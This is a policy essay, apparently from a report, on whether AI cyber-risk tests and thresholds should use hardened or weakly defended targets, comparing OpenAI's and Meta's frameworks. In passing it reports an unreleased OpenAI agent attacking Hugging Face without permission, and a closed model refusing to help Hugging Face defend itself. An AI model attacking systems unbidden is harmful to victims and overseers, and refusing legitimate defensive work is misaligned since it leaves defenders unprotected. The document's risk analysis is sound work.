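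Righetti's example was a large randomized trial in which non-experts would try to make a relatively harmless virus from start to finish, half with AI and half with only the internet. Each would have $50,000, perhaps three months and a simple laboratory. They would have to buy their own equipment and deal with suppliers' checks on customers.

This test is harder mainly because it is closer to the real task. It includes one of society's actual defenses, the suppliers' checks, at whatever strength they have. Righetti's argument therefore supports realistic tests more than hardened ones.

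Hong and colleagues later ran a trial that resembled this proposal in several ways. They gave participants little guidance, blocked email and messaging, and let them read online forums but not post questions. However, they supplied the laboratory and did not require participants to obtain materials.

Righetti had also asked whether a 5% success rate would be enough to justify drastic action, or whether it would have to be 50%. In Hong and colleagues' trial, about 5% of the people with AI completed the core tasks, compared with slightly more of those without it. Even a high success rate would have been weak evidence that the AI helped if the other group had done just as well, although it might have been a reason to worry about how easy the tasks were.

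Hardening the target reverses the pattern Righetti described. A model's success becomes alarming, but its failure is inconclusive, as when GPT-5.6 Sol failed on the hardened Zero Energy network.

Making the target harder makes a test for dangerous abilities more lenient toward the developer, because a model that fails may need fewer safeguards. A developer that chooses an extremely hard target might look rigorous while making a worrying result less likely.

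Testers can also leave room to measure improvement without hardening the target. The U.S. AI Safety Institute suggests varying how much information the model gets about a flaw, and comparing tasks by how long they take human experts. When every attempt succeeds, testers can still compare models by time and cost. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra both solved Zero Energy in every attempt they finished, but the median time fell from 42.6 hours to 15.4. The same comparison would work on a weak target, where the cost of each success matters a lot to a criminal with thousands of possible victims.

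Zero Energy also shows that a hardened test that took five months to build can run out of room to measure improvement. Hard tests are still necessary for comparing the strongest models. Easy tests have become less useful for that because the best models rarely fail them. They remain useful for testing smaller, cheaper models that criminals might download and run in large numbers.

### Results that last

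A developer can test a model before release on a target that other testers can use later. The developer can't control the defenses of every possible victim, and those defenses will change after the release, so a score that depended on them could soon be out of date. Supporters of hardened tests therefore prefer to measure only what the model can do and analyze defenses separately.

Because the benchmark is stable, Murray and colleagues can make a new estimate when a new model comes out by combining its scores with the experts' earlier answers. This would be much harder if the benchmark changed whenever companies improved their security.

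What people can get a model to do also changes after release, so a score from before release can become outdated even if the testers chose the target carefully. OpenAI regards any one-time test as a lower bound on what a model can do, because people keep finding better instructions and tools for it. The U.S. AI Safety Institute points out that no time-limited test can reproduce the efforts of everyone who will experiment with a released model. It advises developers to estimate how much a model might improve through such efforts and to include that in their assessment. AISI's results for Mythos Preview were still improving at the largest computing budget it tried.

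The argument also doesn't favor hardened targets over weak ones. Testers could save a copy of a network with the common mistakes of 2025 and use it unchanged in 2030. The share of real companies that resembled it would have changed by then, but the same is true of a hardened network, and standards of good security may well change faster than people's bad habits.

When defenses change, testers can keep the same networks and update only the weights for how common each level of defense is. The stability argument is a good objection to combining all defenses into a single score, but not a reason to leave out weak targets.

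### Who should pay for poor security

Some objections to testing against weak targets are about fairness. Suppose 2% of companies never change the default passwords on their equipment. Almost any useful model could help someone break into those companies. If developers judged every model by its danger to them, they might have to restrict it for everybody, and the most careless companies would in effect decide what programmers and researchers could use. Companies might also have less reason to improve their security if they expected developers to protect them.

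Restrictions can also hurt defenders. The U.S. AI Safety Institute warns that it may be hard to distinguish an attacker's requests from a security researcher's, so a model that refuses one may refuse the other. Hugging Face ran into this problem when a closed model refused to help it fend off an attack.

These drawbacks are real, but the harm remains, and much of it falls on people such as a clinic's patients, who have no control over its security. A developer might also argue that the criminals would otherwise have used another developer's model. Williams and colleagues compare that argument to a case in which someone works at five asbestos mines and exposure at any two is enough to cause cancer. Each mine's operator could say that its own failure to protect the worker made no difference, but courts in some places would hold all of them liable.

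A developer that includes a harm in its estimate can still choose how to address it. The U.S. AI Safety Institute suggests that developers could give verified defenders early access to a model, so that they can find and fix flaws before attackers can use it. It also cautions that early access helps only to the extent that the fixes spread. A month of early access does nothing for a company that never installs the fixes. Monitoring the model's users for signs of attack, or having suppliers install fixes automatically, would protect that company better. The fairness objection is therefore a good reason to choose remedies carefully, but it doesn't justify leaving harm to careless victims out of the estimate.

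The opposite worry is that attention to defenses could make developers too relaxed. If the estimate of risk depends on how well people can protect themselves, a developer could justify a release by predicting that they will soon be well protected. Such predictions are easy to make and hard to check. Testing against hardened targets relies on them less because it measures whether the model can break in.

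One solution is for the developer to count only the protections that targets have working at the time of release. It could lower its risk estimate later if defenses improved. This would make it harder to use expected improvements as an excuse, though someone outside the company would still have to check the figures.

A hardened test can also encourage a less obvious version of the same excuse. A developer reassured by a failed attack on a well-defended network is assuming that real victims have similar defenses. A December 2025 remark by OpenAI's Fouad Matin raises this problem. He told Axios that the company was concerned about models' growing ability to work for long periods, which makes it more practical to mount brute-force attacks, where the attacker keeps trying possibilities until one works. But he said that "in any defended environment this would be caught pretty easily."

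That was a reasonable judgment about organizations where someone is monitoring for attacks. In later tests, models repeatedly set off alarms that an alert defender could have acted on. The judgment is less certain for newer models, given what OpenAI has since reported about Astra. The Zero Energy results don't refute it, though, because that network had no security team. In the same article, Axios noted that better models could greatly increase the number of people able to carry out cyberattacks, and many of those people could avoid defended environments.

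Matin's remark is therefore more reassuring if more environments are defended. In the latest British survey, only 25% of businesses had a formal plan for responding to incidents. A plan doesn't guarantee that someone would notice an overnight attack and stop it, so the share that could do so may be smaller. Even if a quarter of businesses could catch a noisy attack in time, a test with an alert defender would provide little evidence about the other three-quarters.

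## How risk thresholds describe the target and how they could change

If a developer promises extra safeguards only for models that can defeat hardened targets, it has little reason to test its models on anything else. The wording of a threshold can therefore determine whether anyone measures the danger to the many businesses with poor defenses. OpenAI and Meta both mention the target's defenses in their cyber thresholds, but they describe quite different targets.

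### OpenAI's High and Critical levels

OpenAI rates dangerous capabilities at two levels. A High model significantly increases an existing risk, and OpenAI must have safeguards ready before releasing it. A Critical model creates a new kind of threat, and OpenAI must have safeguards even while developing it.

In cybersecurity, OpenAI counts a model as High if it "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations". Under this definition, a model could do this either by automating whole operations against "reasonably hardened targets" or by automating the discovery and exploitation of flaws that are useful in real attacks. The definition doesn't explain how strong a target's defenses must be for it to count as reasonably hardened.

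A model that defeats only weak targets could still be High, because the words "including by" introduce the two routes as examples, not as the whole test. The hypothetical Model B only greatly reduces the work needed for crude attacks on weak targets, but it should probably count as High because it removes a bottleneck, the attackers' limited labor. OpenAI also mentions growth in the volume of existing attacks when it explains the danger, which supports this reading.

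But evaluators need something to measure, and both examples are easier to test than "bottlenecks". If evaluators in practice test only for the examples, they could miss Model B.

The Critical level is much narrower. A model reaches it by finding and exploiting unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened critical systems without human help, or by inventing and carrying out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal. Helping criminals breach dental practices, in any number, would not make Model B Critical.

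Some evidence suggests that the High level covers models with uneven abilities. OpenAI rated GPT-5.6 Sol as High, and Sol nearly took over AISI's small, weakly defended network but failed every attempt on the hardened one. However, OpenAI may have based the rating on Sol's ability to find software flaws, so the case doesn't show that success against weakly defended networks is enough to reach High.

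The threshold may also start too high. OpenAI released the first model it treated as High for cybersecurity in February 2026. The FortiGate attacker had begun breaking into weakly protected firewalls in January, so any OpenAI model the attacker used at the start was below the threshold. The attacker may have used only other companies' models, and nobody knows how many of the 600 break-ins depended on AI. Still, the campaign suggests that models can help with attacks on weak targets before they reach a level like High.

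In May, OpenAI (2026) published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company complies with California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. OpenAI described the older framework as still the foundation of its approach. The new document sorts cyber capabilities into three tiers, and the top two closely follow High and Critical, although the middle tier adds the condition that the model substantially helps "small organizations", presumably small groups of attackers.

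OpenAI's lowest tier includes material technical help with live attacks that use known methods. One of OpenAI's examples is a coordinated campaign against multiple organizations, which fairly describes what happened to the FortiGate owners. OpenAI could still ban the accounts of people who ran such a campaign, but it might rate a model that helped them no higher than the tier for help that people can already find in public.

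### How OpenAI classified Astra

OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (August 7, 2026) announced that the company could not rule out that Astra, a model still in development, had reached the Critical level. No earlier OpenAI model had been rated above High. The company paused work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements and began monitoring the model wherever it could act on its own.

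OpenAI's framework required it to halt further development of a Critical model until it had specified suitable safeguards. When the framework came out in 2025, AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* pointed out that OpenAI had not yet worked out those safeguards. OpenAI seems to have settled many of them only after it had a model that might need them. Even a threshold that describes the target carefully is less useful if the developer has to invent the response in a hurry.

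OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating on September 1. In tests by its experts, Astra found unknown flaws in a hardened web browser and a hardened operating system and turned them into working attacks. Astra also scored 100% on a benchmark of attacks that use known flaws. Because the model might have seen some of those flaws in training, OpenAI built a newer set of 20, on which Astra did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol. These results are strong evidence that Astra can defeat well-protected software. OpenAI did not estimate how many real organizations the model would expose, and the threshold did not require it to.

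Two days later, the company released the model with stronger protections against misuse, according to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026). In OpenAI's tests, which were designed to trick the models into helping with forbidden cyber tasks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests and Sol refused 59%.

Meanwhile, OpenAI had decided to change the framework itself. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says the company wants to combine its safeguards across training and release and to better account for future models and the environments they work in. One reason was that the agent that attacked Hugging Face in July turned out to be another unreleased OpenAI model, according to Axios. These concerns are mainly about what models might do without permission. Nothing in the announcement suggests that OpenAI plans to reconsider which victims its misuse thresholds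 describe.

OpenAI was still using the old levels in November. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's finding that both models were Critical for cybersecurity and High for biology. Critical is the highest level, so the cybersecurity ratings no longer distinguish OpenAI's strongest models from one another.

### Meta's typical targets

Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, now in its second version, starts from the outcomes Meta wants to prevent. For each outcome, Meta describes one or more scenarios and asks whether a model could "substantially contribute" to them. If releasing the model could contribute that much, its risk is High, and Meta must reduce it before release.

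One of Meta's scenarios is an attack on an organization whose security practices are "typical for that class of environment". This wording covers both a typical bank, which has strong defenses, and a typical dental practice, which has weak ones, without describing either as hardened. The attack must also require much less money or time than it would without advanced AI. This comparison makes Meta's wording fit Model B better than OpenAI's does, and because the baseline is fixed, a series of small increases would not go unnoticed.

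| Cyber threshold | Target's defenses | Skill involved | Cost or scale | Size of loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | "Reasonably hardened" in one of two examples | Not stated | Removes bottlenecks to scale | Not stated |
| OpenAI, Critical | Hardened | Works with little or no human direction | Not stated | Not stated |
| Meta, attack on an organization | Typical for that kind of organization | Not stated | Much less cost or time | Large-scale casualties or "significant financial loss" |
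| Meta, unknown flaws | Current popular software | Flaws that take experts a month or more to find | Much less cost or time | Same as above |
| Meta, scams | Not stated | Not stated | Much less cost or time | Same as above |

OpenAI has a figure for severe harm, hundreds of billions of dollars, but uses it to choose which dangers to track. Meta includes the loss in each outcome but doesn't give an amount.

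Meta's examples of dangerous abilities partly narrow its broad wording. For the attack on a typical organization, Meta lists the ability to carry out a campaign in a large, hardened company network without setting off alarms. A model that failed at this could still break into a typical clinic, where nobody would be monitoring alarms. The list is illustrative, and Meta withholds the full scenarios for security reasons, so outsiders can't tell how well defended its test targets are.

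The size of the loss is the bigger obstacle for Model B. Meta wants to prevent outcomes that are "large scale, devastating, and potentially irreversible". Each breach in the example costs $100,000, which might close a dental practice but would not be a catastrophe for society. Model B's 900 breaches cost $90 million a year in total, but it isn't clear whether Meta would count them together.

### Biology and fraud

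In biology, both companies define their thresholds mainly by the attacker's skill. Under OpenAI's framework, a model is High if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological or chemical threats, beyond what the tools of 2021 offered. A novice is anyone with a basic technical background in the subject. A model is Critical if it lets an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it can complete the whole process without people once it has the right equipment.

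Meta distinguishes three outcomes: less skilled people obtaining known medium-impact weapons, highly skilled people obtaining high-impact weapons, and highly skilled people developing biological weapons with new capabilities.

Neither company mentions the defenses of the people who would be attacked, except when OpenAI explains its Critical level and warns that society would have few protections against a new threat. This omission matters most for known threats, because the same attack could have a medium impact in a well-prepared country and a high impact in another. Meta's categories therefore implicitly depend on public health.

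Only Meta's framework covers fraud. It lists large losses from scams and extortion, and its examples of dangerous abilities include running tens of thousands of realistic accounts and moving money past banks' money-laundering controls. The second example is well chosen, because British banks seem to have reduced losses mainly by making stolen money harder to collect.

However, scams do not clearly meet Meta's own criteria, which require that an outcome cause its harm immediately or be impossible to remedy. Fraud losses build up over months, and banks can return some of the money. Meta handles gradual harms through other processes, so it is hard to know how bad scams would have to become to trigger this threshold.

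OpenAI's closest category to fraud is harmful manipulation, but its examples are political, such as election interference. The company thinks monitoring after release addresses this risk better than testing beforehand. Monitoring is probably also the better approach for fraud, which leaves records in accounts and payment systems, but a company can monitor for scams and still set a limit on how much additional fraud it will accept.

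### What counts as one incident

To meet its legal obligations, OpenAI uses a much lower threshold for severe harm than in its older framework. The definition includes a material contribution to more than 50 deaths, or to $1 billion in property damage or losses, "arising from a single incident".

The last four words of the definition matter. The WannaCry worm would presumably count, because one program caused over $4 billion in losses. Americans reported $17.7 billion in fraud losses in 2025, but these came from hundreds of thousands of mostly unrelated cases, none of them near $1 billion. A model could therefore add greatly to the total without meeting this part of the definition.

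Some campaigns could count as either one incident or many. One hacker's AI agents tried to break into more than 1,200 shopping websites in a few weeks. A regulator could count that as one incident, because one person gave the instructions, or as more than 1,200. Even counted as one incident, the campaign would need 10,000 successful breaches, each causing $100,000 in damage, to reach $1 billion.

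Restricting the definition to single incidents keeps attention on disasters. It is also easier to show that a model contributed to one attack than to a national rise in crime. OpenAI's wording also allows for other severe harms. But a developer that followed only the numbers would have no reason to add up Model B's breaches, and changing the description of the target wouldn't fix that.

### Separate thresholds for depth and breadth

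A developer could set one threshold for the hardest target a model can defeat (depth) and another for the share of real targets it exposes (breadth). Neither OpenAI nor Meta has proposed this pair, which is extrapolated from their frameworks. OpenAI's Critical level measures depth, and Meta's "typical" targets come close to measuring breadth.

Breadth has to include cost to capture the risk that Model B adds. The model succeeds in one out of five attempts on weak targets, as did attackers' old tools, so a simple success rate would show no change. Suppose instead that breadth is the share of firms that an attacker can breach for no more than $1,000 per success. If an attempt used to cost $2,000, each success cost $10,000 and no firm was within the limit. If Model B cuts the cost of an attempt to $200, each success costs $1,000. If half of all firms are weak and a single attempt breaches one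 in five of those, the model exposes 10% of firms.

| | Hardest target defeated | Share of firms breached for $1,000 or less per success |
|---|---|---|
| Old tools | Weak | 0% |
| Model A, assuming it costs $50,000 per success | Hardened | 0% |
| Model B | Weak | 10% |

Model A crosses a depth threshold, and Model B crosses a breadth threshold. Very strong models might cross both. GPT-6.2 Astra, for example, defeated AISI's hardened network at a median cost of $168. Adding a breadth threshold would therefore help most with smaller, cheaper models that aren't near the frontier, especially those that anyone can download.

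Testers could measure success and cost themselves, but the share of firms at each level of defense would have to come from surveys or from the records of insurers and security providers. A developer could game the result by testing networks that are slightly better defended than real ones, or by giving the model too little time. It could also wait for the results and then set the cost limit just below what its model needs. To prevent this, an outside body would have to set the test networks, the time allowed and the cost limit in advance.

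### Limits on expected losses

A more direct approach is to set a limit on the losses that a model is expected to add. Both Anterola and colleagues and the SaferAI researchers have shown how to estimate these losses. OpenAI also estimates the severity and probability of cyber and biological harm, but where it can, it expresses these risks as capability tiers rather than as a yearly loss.

Meta argues that a framework based on outcomes should last longer because the outcomes worth preventing change less than AI models' abilities. This supports thresholds based on harm. OpenAI's experience is consistent with the argument, since OpenAI's highest cyber level stopped distinguishing between new models within three months. A limit of $50 million in losses a year wouldn't have this problem, because larger losses could still be measured.

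Model B, which adds $90 million a year, would exceed that limit. But if enough firms responded by updating their software, the figure could drop to $40 million, below the limit. The estimate can also depend heavily on unknown facts, such as the number of ransomware gangs.

One response is to act on the top of the plausible range. OpenAI already does something similar with capabilities. When it couldn't rule out that a model had crossed a threshold, as with Astra, it treated the model as if it had. But with such wide ranges, many fairly harmless models would also exceed a loss limit, so the limit should trigger inexpensive measures, such as closer monitoring of accounts, before it triggers a delay.

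Rare catastrophes need their own limit, because society can recover from many small losses but might not recover from a disaster with the same expected harm.

The data would have to come from several places. Police forces have complaints, insurers have claims, and companies that help victims recover know what the damage cost. Only the developer can see how criminals use a model on its own service. A government agency could require all of them to report, but somebody would still have to estimate attacks that used downloaded models and attacks that nobody noticed.

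Developers would have many ways to bias the estimate. They could assume fewer attackers, or leave out a type of fraud because the data are poor. They could also release several models that each add $40 million, without any of them crossing the $50 million limit. Publishing the assumptions would help with the first two, and a limit on the combined effect of a company's models would prevent the third.

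### Reassessment when defenses change

A developer could also promise to reconsider a model when its likely victims become easier or harder to attack. The U.S. AI Safety Institute recommended revising estimates when this happens, and Meta's and OpenAI's procedures allow for it. Meta updates its published risk report when circumstances change enough to materially alter the assessment, for example after a major incident involving the model or a decision to let people download it. OpenAI records the foreseeable conditions under which its reasons for accepting a risk might no longer hold.

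Meta's examples concern the model and its availability, but a change in the victims' situation could fit the same rule. Suppose the companies that help victims recover run out of capacity, as some reportedly did in the autumn of 2026, and the average loss doubles to $200,000. Model B's additional harm rises from $90 million to $180 million a year, even though the model is the same and attacks succeed no more often. Reassessment could also allow the developer to safely relax some restrictions, if firms improved their defenses enough to cancel out Model B's additional breaches.

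One difficulty is that information about defenses arrives slowly. The British government surveys businesses once a year, and its latest interviews ended in December 2025. By comparison, OpenAI released Astra 27 days after suspecting it was Critical. Security providers and software makers could supply monthly figures on how quickly customers install fixes, though some of these figures would leave out firms without a security provider.

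A developer also can't recall a model that people have downloaded. If defenses get worse afterward, a new assessment can warn the public, but the developer can't add safeguards to copies on other people's computers. Anyone planning to release a downloadable model therefore needs to consider how defenses might fail over several years.

Developers could game this option by reassessing only after good news. They could prevent that by naming the triggers for reassessment before release, including some that would lead to tighter safeguards. For example, a developer that relies on American DNA screening to reduce biological risk could commit to a new assessment if the new rules don't take full effect in October 2027. A public agency would be a better judge than the developer of whether a trigger had occurred.

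### Early access for defenders

Developers can also change the defenses by giving defenders a new model first. OpenAI, for example, offered Astra's most advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers, then expanded access to defenders through a program called Daybreak Blue. It followed in November with a specialized model, which OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* describes as a tool for finding exploitable flaws and developing fixes. According to Abdullahi's *OpenAI Unveils GPT-6 Cyber* (2026), only authorized security researchers can use it.

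A head start is most useful against a model like Astra that can find new flaws. In OpenAI's tests, Astra found two such flaws in the software it was attacking, and the company began reporting them to the software's maintainers.

A head start helps Model B's victims much less, because most of them haven't installed fixes that already exist. To help them, a developer should offer early access to companies that look after many small firms' computers. Nearly half of British businesses have an outside security provider, and one provider might be able to use AI to find and repair the same mistake at hundreds of customers.

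Such companies are also attractive targets, as the ConnectWise attack showed, and a criminal who stole a provider's account might gain access to the restricted model. Strict checks reduce that danger but make it harder for small providers to join, since they are less able than large security companies to spend weeks on an application. OpenAI also expected Astra's safeguards to interfere with legitimate work more than it ultimately intended.

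Early access for defenders could become part of a threshold if the developer had to show results before a wider release. The best measure would be the share of affected computers that have the fix, which software makers can often estimate from their update systems. The number of defenders who joined or flaws they found would be easier to report, but both numbers can rise while small firms stay exposed. A developer could also sell early access to its largest customers and call them all defenders. An independent check of which firms received help and how many of their systems were repaired would make that harder.
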